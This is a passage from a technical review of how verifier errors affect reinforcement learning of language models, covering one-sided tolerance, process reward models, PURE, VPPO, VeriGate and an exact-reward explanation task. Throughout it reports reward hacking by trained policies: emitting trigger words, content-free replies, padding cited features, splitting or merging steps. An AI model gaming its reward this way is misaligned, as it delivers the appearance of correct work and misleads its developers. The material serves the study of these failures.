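The near-miss rule accepts answers on both sides of the right one. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side, either above or below the right answer. This verifier has a lower initial FPR because it accepts fewer wrong answers, but it produced worse policies, especially with OLMo.

They suggest that a one-sided tolerance teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate. If the right answer is 79.637 and the tolerance is 10%, the two-sided rule accepts answers from about 71.7 to 87.6. A policy that can't add exactly is safest aiming for the middle of that range, which is the right answer. If the verifier accepts only the upper half, the middle is about 83.6, so aiming there is safer than aiming for the right answer.

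In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) held the error rate fixed and still got different outcomes. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications, with the 100 two-digit strings as possible answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong string. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong string.

Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong string, training cut this to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong string, 16.0% of accepted answers were wrong after training, and true accuracy was only 84.0%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten shared-string runs, so the average is a poor guide to any single run.

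Sharing a wrong string across problems has an effect because the problems share the model's parameters. If the policy gives a wrong string on a problem where the verifier rejects it, the update makes that string less likely on other problems too. A string that the verifier accepts everywhere doesn't get these downward updates. When each problem had its own parameters, the effect of sharing a string disappeared. In the same environment, two repairs to the verifier that removed equally many errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

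The words and phrases in the arithmetic study are like the shared string because the verifier accepts them on every problem. A learned verifier that, for example, accepts any confident conclusion could therefore do more harm than one that makes the same number of unrelated mistakes.

### Alternating with a true verifier

Longer training doesn't repair a plateau or a collapse, so Egashira and colleagues tried using the perfect verifier for some training steps. For the faults that cause a plateau, using it on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For "python", one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, but using it on every second step prevented the collapse.

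In most cases the policy still learned the trigger, and the faulty verifier's FPR still rose to 1, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct working. Because the faulty verifier then accepted everything, its training steps had little effect, and the policy learned from the perfect verifier's steps. This explains why plateaus are easier to repair. Once every output contains "Certainly", the faulty verifier's steps do little further harm, while with "python" they keep rewarding invented results until the policy has learned to combine the word with real arithmetic.

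If the faulty steps contribute almost nothing, the gain from alternation may come entirely from the steps without the faulty verifier. At one step in ten, a 500-step run has 50 of these, with 12,800 checked outputs. The natural comparison is a run with only those 50 steps. If it did equally well, there would be no reason to keep the faulty verifier.

Some outside source of correct verdicts seems necessary. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers can't tell from a record of prompts, outputs and the faulty verifier's verdicts whether any accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if all of them were right. For the same reason, no method that relies only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without a risk of making correct answers rarer too. They propose checking the correctness of some accepted outputs and using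 those labels to adjust the updates. The proof assumes that developers know nothing about correctness beyond the verdicts. In practice, someone who reads a few outputs may notice at once that a policy is only repeating its instructions.

### Beyond arithmetic and hand-made rules

The main patterns held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms. Egashira and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with OLMo3-32B and saw the same delays, plateaus and collapse, although they could run only 250 steps. The small size of the two main policies is therefore less of a concern than the narrow task.

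Still, the result of a fault depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" and so learned normally under that rule. But accepting near misses made it collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.0001, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers. Faults can also interact. When the verifier rejected all English answers and accepted other outputs containing "Certainly", OLMo collapsed completely, but Qwen was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and stopped using the word.

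All of these verifiers judge final answers. A policy rewarded for every step could also increase its total reward by changing the number of steps. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) examines this case with an exact process reward.

The researchers also wrote the rules by hand, and a real verifier's errors may be easier or harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that the incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and that false positives didn't become more common over 800 training steps. This may be because each test suite missed something different, so no single habit raised the reward on many problems.

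*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a less reassuring result with a real judge. GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, marked answers to medical questions against lists of criteria, and a panel of stronger models checked the criteria that it newly accepted as satisfied during training. The panel rejected about 39% of these at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training, for policies of three sizes. The judge's new acceptances therefore became less trustworthy as the policy learned, although the share isn't an FPR because it covers only newly accepted items.

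### A more accurate verifier and a worse policy

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared a learned verifier's accuracy on fixed data with the results of training a policy against it. The task was to decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches the reference answer. A program checked each answer first and rejected 14% of correct answers on average, so a language model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked everything the program rejected.

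Huang and colleagues used this second verifier with and without fine-tuning. On fixed data, fine-tuning raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. When they then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 55.0% with the program alone, 57.3% with the original verifier added and 55.6% with the fine-tuned one added. After training on a second dataset, average accuracy was 58.7% with the original verifier and 55.5% with the fine-tuned one.

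These scores come from the best point in each run, so they understate the damage. After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, while the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts on the same outputs did not. The GPT-4o reward later fell steeply, and the policy's test accuracy collapsed. The policy had begun to give answers with no mathematical content, and the verifier accepted them.

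The FPR on the fixed data did not reveal this. On the sample from the main training dataset, about 7% of the answers that reached the second verifier were correct. Together with the published precision and recall, this implies an FPR of about 2% both before and after fine-tuning. The average FPR was low because the fixed data consisted of models' attempts to solve the problems, which seldom included the kind of answer that fooled the verifier.

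The original verifier was vulnerable too. When Huang and colleagues tested it on deliberately meaningless or misleading answers, it accepted between a fifth and a quarter of them in four of six categories. Yet the policy trained with it never started producing such answers. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to discover them, in which case the same verifier could fail with a better policy.

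Higher accuracy on fixed data isn't harmful in itself. A larger verifier that gives its verdict directly, without writing out its reasoning, had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78. It accepted almost none of the deceptive answers, and during training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers of this kind because they produce no intermediate reasoning that an answer could distort. The training evidence comes from a single run, and this verifier also differed in size and training data from the one that failed.

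## PURE: training a policy on the step scores of a process reward model

A policy trained on a PRM's step scores can gain by writing more steps or fewer, depending on how the training algorithm combines the scores. Algorithms usually add them up. PURE, a training method from April 2025, uses the lowest score instead.

### Sum, average, product and minimum

Suppose one correct solution has 6 steps and another has 12, and a PRM gives every step in both a score of 0.75. A more lenient PRM scores each step 0.2 higher. The table shows the reward for each solution under four rules.

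| Rule | 6 steps at 0.75 | 12 steps at 0.75 | 6 steps at 0.95 | 12 steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Minimum | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When the step scores are summed, the offset adds 1.2 to the short solution and 2.4 to the long one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from both, which leaves the difference between them unchanged, so a lenient PRM favors longer solutions. An offset of −0.2 has the opposite effect. If scores can't fall below 0, an extra step never lowers the sum, and a harsh PRM only reduces how much the step adds. If scores can be negative, as they can in PURE, a harsh PRM can make every extra step lower the sum.

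*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already reported that a policy can collect an excessive total reward from a PRM by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies rewards the difference between adjacent steps' scores, so most terms cancel in the sum and the total stops growing with length. *ProRL* (2026) describes the same problem in a recommendation system. With positive step rewards, the system soon produced paths of the maximum length, about ten steps. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward worked only for a very narrow range of values, so the method subtracts an estimate of the average step reward instead.

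Multiplying the step scores favors short solutions, as in PRMBench's best-of-8 test. A harsher verifier strengthens this preference. If every step scores 0.95, the short solution scores 1.4 times as high as the long one, but if every step scores 0.75, it scores 5.6 times as high.

When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, a constant offset shifts every solution's score equally, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. This corrects only equal shifts. If a harsh PRM gives very low scores to some correct steps at random, the minimum favors short solutions too, because they contain fewer steps that the PRM could misjudge.

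A constant offset also cancels when the reward is based on the average step score, but a policy can raise the average by splitting correct steps. If the PRM gives four correct steps 1 and one wrong step 0, the average is 0.80. Splitting each correct step in two raises it to 0.89. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this behavior from a policy whose reward was 40% step average and 60% verdict on the whole solution. The number of steps and the reward both rose steadily during training.

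### How PURE assigns credit

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, developed PURE because of a mismatch between selection and training. In best-of-N, developers often rank solutions by their lowest step score, but in reinforcement learning they usually add the scores. PURE uses the minimum for both. In a solution with n steps, the reward that it credits to step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w

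G_t = 0 if t > w

where r_t is the PRM's score for step t and w is the position of the lowest score. Every step up to the worst one receives the worst step's score, and the steps after it receive nothing.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues approximate this rule by transforming each score:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

The transform gives low scores most of the weight. When the temperature T is small, the transformed scores add up to roughly the minimum score, so the usual summation code doesn't need to change.

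The next table shows a real nine-step training example in which the policy plans for three steps and then attempts a solution. The scores follow from the published sums. For this illustration, the team set T to 1 and omitted the baseline, the average that the algorithm normally subtracts.

| Step | PRM score | Credit with the sum | Credit with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
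| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and the attempted solution less likely. With PURE, all nine steps become less likely, and step 5, the first with a negative score, gets the largest penalty. At T = 1, PURE's total is −0.14, far from the true minimum of −0.70. At T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, it would be about −0.66.

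Adding a constant to every PRM score doesn't change the weights, so each solution's total rises by that constant. PURE's baseline removes only a small part of this increase, because it divides by the maximum length of 8,192 tokens instead of the actual length. The rest makes updates noisier but doesn't favor long or short solutions on average.

### Results with and without checked answers

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K to make PURE's PRM. Its average F1 on ProcessBench is 57.5, close to the 56.5 of the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same human labels. Zhang and colleagues' PRM accepted most correct solutions but missed many errors, so PURE's PRM is probably lenient too, although Cheng and colleagues don't report its acceptance rates.

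The PURE experiments trained three base models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight solutions per problem. One version used only PRM scores. Another used only checked answers, for which a program compared the final answer with a reference. A third, the mixture, used PRM scores for every problem and checked answers for a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

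| Base model | Before training | PRM scores | Checked answers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

PRM scores alone did about as well as checked answers, and the runs with PRM scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The mixture did best for all three models. Its 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC23, a 40-problem test where it scored 82.5% and the other two versions each scored 60.0%. Without AMC23, the averages for that model are 46.0% for the mixture, 45.4% for PRM scores and 45.3% for checked answers. The mixture's advantage is clearer for the other two base models, at about 2.5 to 3.5 points without AMC23.

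The runs that summed the scores collapsed at training step 25, with or without checked answers. By step 80, their average accuracy was around 30%, well below the untrained model's 39.5%. Summing failed in this setup, but it isn't clear from these runs exactly why. Summing also produces larger rewards and so larger updates, which may have contributed to the collapse. Cheng and colleagues don't report a run with averaged scores or with scores centred on zero.

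PURE's use of the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In the run with PRM scores alone, the PRM reward kept rising after training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same happened in every run that used only PRM scores. The table doesn't show the decline because it reports the best saved version of each policy. A developer with no checked answers would have trouble knowing when to stop training.

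### Where the failures came from

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking. Only one results from a constant offset, and that offset came from the training algorithm, not the PRM.

**Thinking without solving.** When trained on the sum of the step scores, the policy learned to plan and never calculate. Asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12, it wrote seven steps of advice, such as using identities and combining constant terms, but gave no number. This happened because the PRM scores planning steps higher than attempts at a solution. Those scores may not be mistakes, since a plan can be free of errors. A constant offset in the scores also matters, because if the PRM were harsh enough to score planning steps below zero, adding them would lower the sum.

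The policy gave one-step answers when the team used a different baseline, which subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions from every step. Longer solutions therefore lost more. Suppose the other solutions have six steps and a lowest score of 0.6, so their transformed scores average 0.1 per step. A twelve-step solution with the same lowest score gets 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, while a one-step solution gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

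The policy responded by leaving out the blank lines that separate steps. In one example, it worked through an entire geometry problem in a single step and got √545 instead of 30. An offset in the PRM's scores would determine whether the incentive favors fewer steps or more. If the lowest scores were −0.6, the twelve-step solution would get 0.6 and the one-step solution −0.5. With this baseline, a lenient PRM encourages short solutions and a harsh one encourages long ones, the reverse of the effect with a plain sum.

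Training on PRM scores alone eventually led the policy to give replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or empty ones. The PRM gave these replies high scores. It reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't take into account that no further step follows. The error is tied to the absence of any mathematics in the reply, and an equal shift of all scores wouldn't cause it. Using the minimum step score may have made the problem worse, because an answer with only one step has only one chance of a low score.

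Cheng and colleagues call this failure inevitable with current PRMs of this type and recommend adding a check of final answers against reference answers. Giving the lowest reward to any response without a final answer might also work, and it needs no reference answers. Cheng and colleagues didn't reward format, so their experiments don't test this.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes biases in how rewards are assigned to individual steps from biases towards surface features such as length.

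A fourth failure fits neither cause. In a run of Qwen2.5-7B with the mixture and doubled PRM scores, accuracy collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, the only long, repetitive responses were wrong ones. At step 361, a few long, repetitive responses reached the right final answer, and the checking program accepted them. Five updates later, most of the policy's responses were repetitive.

Cheng and colleagues blame the accepted responses. The checking program judged their final answers correctly, and the PRM apparently didn't penalize the repetition. On PRMBench, their PRM averaged 52.2 on redundant and circular steps, compared with 70.2 on factual and logical errors. One long response can reinforce the same phrase at hundreds of positions, which could explain the speed.

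The evidence that repetitive correct answers caused the collapse comes from one run, and they may have been a symptom instead. Giving such responses a reward of 0 didn't help much. Cheng and colleagues found that the policy then repeated itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition detector missed.

### VPPO: using the PRM only to find the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a PRM more narrowly, to find the first step that scores below 0.8 in a solution with a wrong final answer. Its method, VPPO, gives the tokens before that step, called the good prefix, a value of 0.5 and the rest a value of 0. Every token of a correct solution gets 1. VPPO then subtracts the group's average value.

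For example, if all the solutions in a group are wrong and the good prefix makes up a third of each, the average is 0.17, so the prefixes get an advantage of 0.33 and the remaining tokens get −0.17. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from this group. If half the solutions are correct, the average rises to 0.58, so a good prefix in a wrong solution gets −0.08 and the tokens after it get −0.58. For their strongest starting model, Liu and colleagues replaced negative values on the prefix with zero.

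The paper motivates the method with 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% of which contained at least one correct step before the first error. On eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model found no correct solution in 32 attempts from scratch, but found at least one when it continued from good prefixes. The comparison is uneven because the model made 32 attempts from each prefix, or up to about 1,000 per problem.

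The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 34.0% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| Average PRM score mixed with checked answer | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

VPPO also omits the division by the standard deviation, so the second row is the fairest comparison. VPPO improves on it by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Mixing average PRM scores into the reward gave worse results than leaving the PRM out.

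VPPO's first version rewarded the whole good prefix (the steps before the first error), which led to step inflation. In one example, the policy used 26 numbered steps for a problem that another version solved in 4. The policy can gain reward by splitting a step that contains an error, because the step's correct opening then becomes part of the prefix. This incentive would exist even with a PRM that always found the first error, because it comes from how a step is defined. Leaving the last part of the prefix, a stretch as long as the problem statement, unrewarded greatly reduced the number of steps and raised the smaller base model's average accuracy from 34.4% to 35.4%.

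Adding a constant to every step score can no longer directly reward longer solutions, but it can change where the PRM marks an error. Liu and colleagues tested thresholds with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong final answers. Raising the threshold has the same effect as making the PRM harsher.

| Threshold | First error located | Flag too early | Flag too late | No flag |
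|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.3% | 11.2% | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| 0.8 | 63.2% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 58.5% | 34.4% | 4.5% | 2.7% |

A harsh PRM flags correct steps, which shortens the rewarded prefix. Some correct steps then get no credit, but they wouldn't get any under GRPO either. A moderately lenient PRM is worse, because it flags errors late and wrong steps get credit. An extremely lenient PRM does less damage, because when it flags nothing in a solution with a wrong answer, VPPO gives none of the steps credit.

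These rates were measured on fixed data, so a policy might still learn to write its mistakes in a form the PRM accepts. The PRM would then flag an error later, and the reward would extend over more steps. Keeping the value of a prefix well below that of a correct answer limits what the policy gains from this. When Liu and colleagues raised the prefix value from 0.5 to 0.9, average accuracy fell to 33.0%, slightly below that of GRPO.

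### VeriGate: using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) instead uses PRM scores only when all eight answers in a group are wrong. If the group contains both correct and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO with checked answers. If all are correct, the group provides no reward signal. Agrawal also led the PRISM study.

For the all-wrong groups, VeriGate adds up the scores from each step to the end of the solution:

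c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

Here S is the number of steps. To get a step's advantage, the method then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group from the step's own sum and divides the result by the standard deviation of the sums.

The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the PRM. The averages over six mathematics tests were calculated from the published scores. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that uses no PRM.

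| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checked answers, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Checked answers, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only for all-wrong groups | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step scores for every group | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Agrawal, Liu and Huang report average relative gains over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. About 70% of the smaller model's gain comes from AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The gate itself seems to matter most, since it also raised the product rule's accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%.

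The scores for the ungated product match, to two decimal places, those of the policy trained with the unchanged PRM in the PRISM study, so they probably come from the same run. PRISM's improvement on GSM8K still left the policy at 42.5%, far below the 71.1% that GRPO with checked answers reached.

On a set of hard problems, the product-trained policy received an average reward of 0.51 from the Qwen PRM but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, a PRM it hadn't trained against. VeriGate's policy received 0.20 from Qwen and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd. The product-trained policy had evidently learned what the Qwen PRM in particular scores highly. VeriGate's higher score from Math-Shepherd is weaker evidence that its policy reasons better, because both policies answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly.

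Wrong solutions whose step scores had a high product also tended to be longer than those with a low product. A constant offset can't explain this, since multiplying more scores below 1 lowers the product. The PRM must have given higher scores to the steps of these long, highly structured solutions, so its error was tied to a feature of the solutions.

VeriGate has its own length incentive. Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove that adding a constant to all the sums c_j doesn't change the advantages. But a lenient PRM adds a constant to each step score, which raises the sums by different amounts. In a group with one six-step and one twelve-step solution, adding 0.2 to every score raises the sum at the first step by 1.2 in the short solution and 2.4 in the long one, but raises the sum at each last step by only 0.2. Subtracting the average increase of 1.1 leaves the long solution's first step with a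 gain of 1.3, the short one's with a gain of 0.1, and both last steps with a loss of 0.9. Leniency favors first steps that lead to long solutions and discourages final steps.

A uniformly harsh PRM wouldn't remove this incentive. If it gave every step 0.1, dividing by the standard deviation would produce the same advantages as if it gave every step 0.9. In both cases, the advantage would depend only on how many steps remain. The gate limits this effect to problems on which every attempt fails, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter model these made up 46% of MATH problems before training and 40% after one pass of GRPO through the data.

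## An exact process reward: comparing optimistic and pessimistic verifiers

In the experiments with PURE, VPPO and VeriGate, a program could check the policy's final answers, but nothing measured its reasoning exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a preprint from November 2026, uses a task in which a program can calculate exactly how good the reasons in every output are. The team trained one policy against this exact reward and against seven flawed versions of it. They call a verifier optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low. They found that optimistic verifiers do more damage per ranking error, and advise developers to err on the pessimistic side if they must choose.

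### Explaining why a request was blocked

In this task, an ordered list of rules, called a gate, allows or blocks an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination of the data, the user's role and the number of earlier violations. The policy, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision.

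There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all. A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision whatever values the other features take. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if you remove any feature.

*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same team, gives an example in which an agent tries to email credentials to a public web domain. One rule blocks outbound messages that contain credentials and go to a public or unknown domain. The tool, the destination and the credentials therefore make up the minimal reason. The user is also unauthenticated and has two earlier violations. These facts look suspicious but don't affect this decision.

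To compute the true reward, a program finds the features that an explanation cites and combines precision and recall into an F1 score. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to a minimal reason, and recall is the share of that reason's features that the explanation cites. If there are several minimal reasons, the program uses the one the explanation covers best. It also deducts from the reward for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

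The table shows how three explanations of the blocked email would score without the deductions. The last three columns show their scores under flawed versions of the reward.

| Features cited | True reward | Sufficiency | Recall-only | Outcome-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three that matter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same three and five irrelevant ones | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two of the three | 0.80 | Below 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

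The padded explanation in the second row has perfect recall but a precision of 3/8. Padding with features resembles the padding with steps in the previous section, except that each explanation gets one score instead of one per step.

### Seven flawed verifiers

Each flawed verifier changes one part of the calculation:

- **Outcome-only** checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
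- **Sufficiency** measures how far the cited features force the decision, so irrelevant additions cost nothing.
- **Recall-only** leaves out precision.
- **Extraction noise** randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited, with a probability of 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30.
- **Coarse taxonomy** treats related features as interchangeable, such as the flags for personal, credential and financial data.
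- **Stale policy** uses a rule list with one rule missing.
- **LLM judge** uses Claude Haiku instead of a program to find the cited features.

Only the last is a learned verifier, and it only has to recognise which features a text mentions.

### Auditing the verifiers before training

The team tested the verifiers on prepared explanations of 60 requests. Some were faithful, some were incomplete, and some were padded with every feature. Others gave only the decision, the wrong decision, or only irrelevant features. The team compared each verifier's scores with the true rewards in two ways.

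The signed gap is the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward, so it is positive for an optimistic verifier and negative for a pessimistic one. The selection error is again the probability of preferring the worse of two outputs, with a tie counting as half an error. On the three explanations above, the recall-only verifier has a signed gap of (0 + 0.45 − 0.13)/3, or about +0.11. It ties the faithful and padded explanations and ranks both above the incomplete one, which is correct for the faithful explanation but incorrect for the padded one. Its selection error on these three pairs is (0.5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.5.

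This audit needs no policy, but its results depend on the test explanations and the requests. It exposes padding because the team thought to include padded texts. The recall-only verifier had a selection error of 0.132 on requests from one fixed gate and 0.193 on requests from the training gates.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an audit that doesn't require guessing the exploit. The audit sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained policy and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives rewarded on each task during training. Those false positives hardly affected accuracy on new problems, so an audit can show where a verifier is lenient without predicting how much harm the leniency will do.

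Both audits need a source of correct verdicts, consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues that training records alone can't reveal accepted errors.

### Results after 150 training steps

The team first fine-tuned the policy on a stronger model's explanations, after which it had a true reward of 0.731 on 96 requests from gates it never trained on. They then trained it for 150 steps with groups of eight explanations, measuring each explanation's reward relative to its group's average, as in GRPO. The audit figures below come from requests on the training gates. Two values in a cell are from two runs with different random seeds.

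| Verifier | Signed gap | Selection error | Steps without a signal | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | +0.185 | 0.209 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | +0.052 | 0.193 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | +0.163 | 0.453 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Coarse taxonomy | +0.020 | 0.036 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| LLM judge | −0.067 | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |
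| Stale policy | −0.083 | 0.066 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Noise, 0.05 | −0.027 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 0.15 | −0.060 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 0.30 | −0.117 | 0.351 | 0 | 0.641 |

The sufficiency verifier produced clear reward hacking. Its scores reached 1.000 and 0.988 late in the two training runs, while the true reward fell below its starting value. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations also became shorter, so a length check wouldn't have caught the padding. In one late example, the policy cited eight features when only three mattered, and the verifier gave it a perfect score. The recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour.

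The outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error but caused less damage. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually got the same reward. This left no learning signal on 137 of the 150 training steps, and the policy ended close to where it started.

The reward kept some signal at every noise rate, but training at the two higher rates still made the policy worse than it was before training. With ten features, a rate of 0.15 changes at least one feature in about 80% of explanations. At a rate of 0.30, an explanation that cites exactly the right three features appears, on average, to cite 2.1 relevant and 2.1 irrelevant ones. An explanation that cites all ten appears to cite 2.1 relevant and 4.9 irrelevant ones, so citing irrelevant features still lowers the expected score.

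The theory of random errors predicts slower learning here, not a decline. Unreliable updates may explain the decline. In an earlier setup with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of an update, the true reward fell to 0.083 with noise at 0.15. In that setup, it also fell, to 0.401, in one run with the exact reward, so the training algorithm itself was unstable.

### A judge with the wrong level and the right ranking

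At the start of training, the LLM judge gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.884, although their true reward was 0.731. The team informally expected the policy to exploit this overscoring. Instead, its true reward rose to 0.865, about the same as the average of 0.871 when training with the exact reward.

The judge's selection error of 0.090 helps explain this result more than its generous scores do, because subtracting the group's average removes any inflation common to all eight explanations.

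The stale-policy verifier is an even clearer case. At the end of its two runs, its scores averaged 0.619 and 0.458, while the true rewards were 0.875 and 0.840. Part of this error affects whole groups equally and so cancels within them. When the missing rule changes the decision, the verifier penalises every explanation that states the real decision.

The judge's result comes from one run, and the two runs with the exact reward differ by 0.067, so a small harm could have gone unnoticed. The judge's task was also easier than that of most learned verifiers, because it didn't have to check whether the reasons were correct.

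The judge was pessimistic on the prepared explanations, with a signed gap of −0.067, but optimistic on those the policy wrote. Because the sign of a verifier's gap can depend on the texts used to measure it, the sign is an unreliable predictor of what training will do.

### Damage per unit of ranking error

The team defines damage as the average true reward after training with the exact reward minus the true reward after training with the flawed verifier. They fitted a simple formula to the 13 runs with flawed verifiers:

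damage ≈ slope × selection error × share of useful steps

A step is useful if the eight rewards in the group aren't all equal. The slope is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, close to the actual 0.204. For the outcome-only run, it gives 0.071, less than half the actual 0.158.

The team's explanation is that an optimistic verifier with ranking errors rewards a bad behaviour that the policy can learn, so the policy moves steadily towards it. A pessimistic verifier wastes part of the reward signal by mislabelling good work.

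However, the difference between the slopes depends heavily on the last factor in the formula. Refitting the published data without that factor gives slopes of 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses their order. Much of this reversal comes from the outcome-only run, which combines the largest selection error with almost no training. Without that run, the slopes are 1.01 and 0.76, a much smaller difference than in the original fit.

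The hacking may also lower the share of useful steps. Once a policy pads every explanation, the sufficiency verifier gives all eight a perfect score and the step has no signal. The formula then attributes the damage to fewer steps, which makes the optimistic slope steeper. The team recommends estimating this share from a short trial run, but that run could end before the padding becomes common.

We can avoid the formula by comparing verifiers with similar selection errors. The recall-only and sufficiency verifiers have selection errors of 0.193 and 0.209, and noise at 0.15 has 0.192. In the original experiment, the two verifiers caused damage of 0.179 to 0.232 and the noise caused 0.193 and 0.223, so the policies ended up about equally bad. Optimistic verifiers needed fewer useful steps to do this damage, but that difference doesn't help a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps.

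### What replicated

The team repeated the experiment with a second implementation of the training code and varied the model, numerical precision and other settings. The next table compares the damage in the original experiment with the damage in the replication whose setup was most similar. Each replication run is compared with its own exact-reward run. The standard errors are about 0.03.

| Verifier | Selection error | Original damage | Damage in the replication |
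|---|---|---|---|
| Recall-only | 0.193 | 0.179 | 0.122 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.204, 0.232 | 0.083, 0.093 |
| Noise, 0.15 | 0.192 | 0.193, 0.223 | 0.018, 0.012 |
| Noise, 0.30 | 0.351 | 0.230 | 0.071, 0.068 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | 0.158 | 0.019, 0.094 |

Here the asymmetry doesn't depend on counting useful steps. At similar selection errors, the two verifiers that ignore padding caused at least four times as much damage as the noise. This is better evidence for the team's view than the original experiment was.

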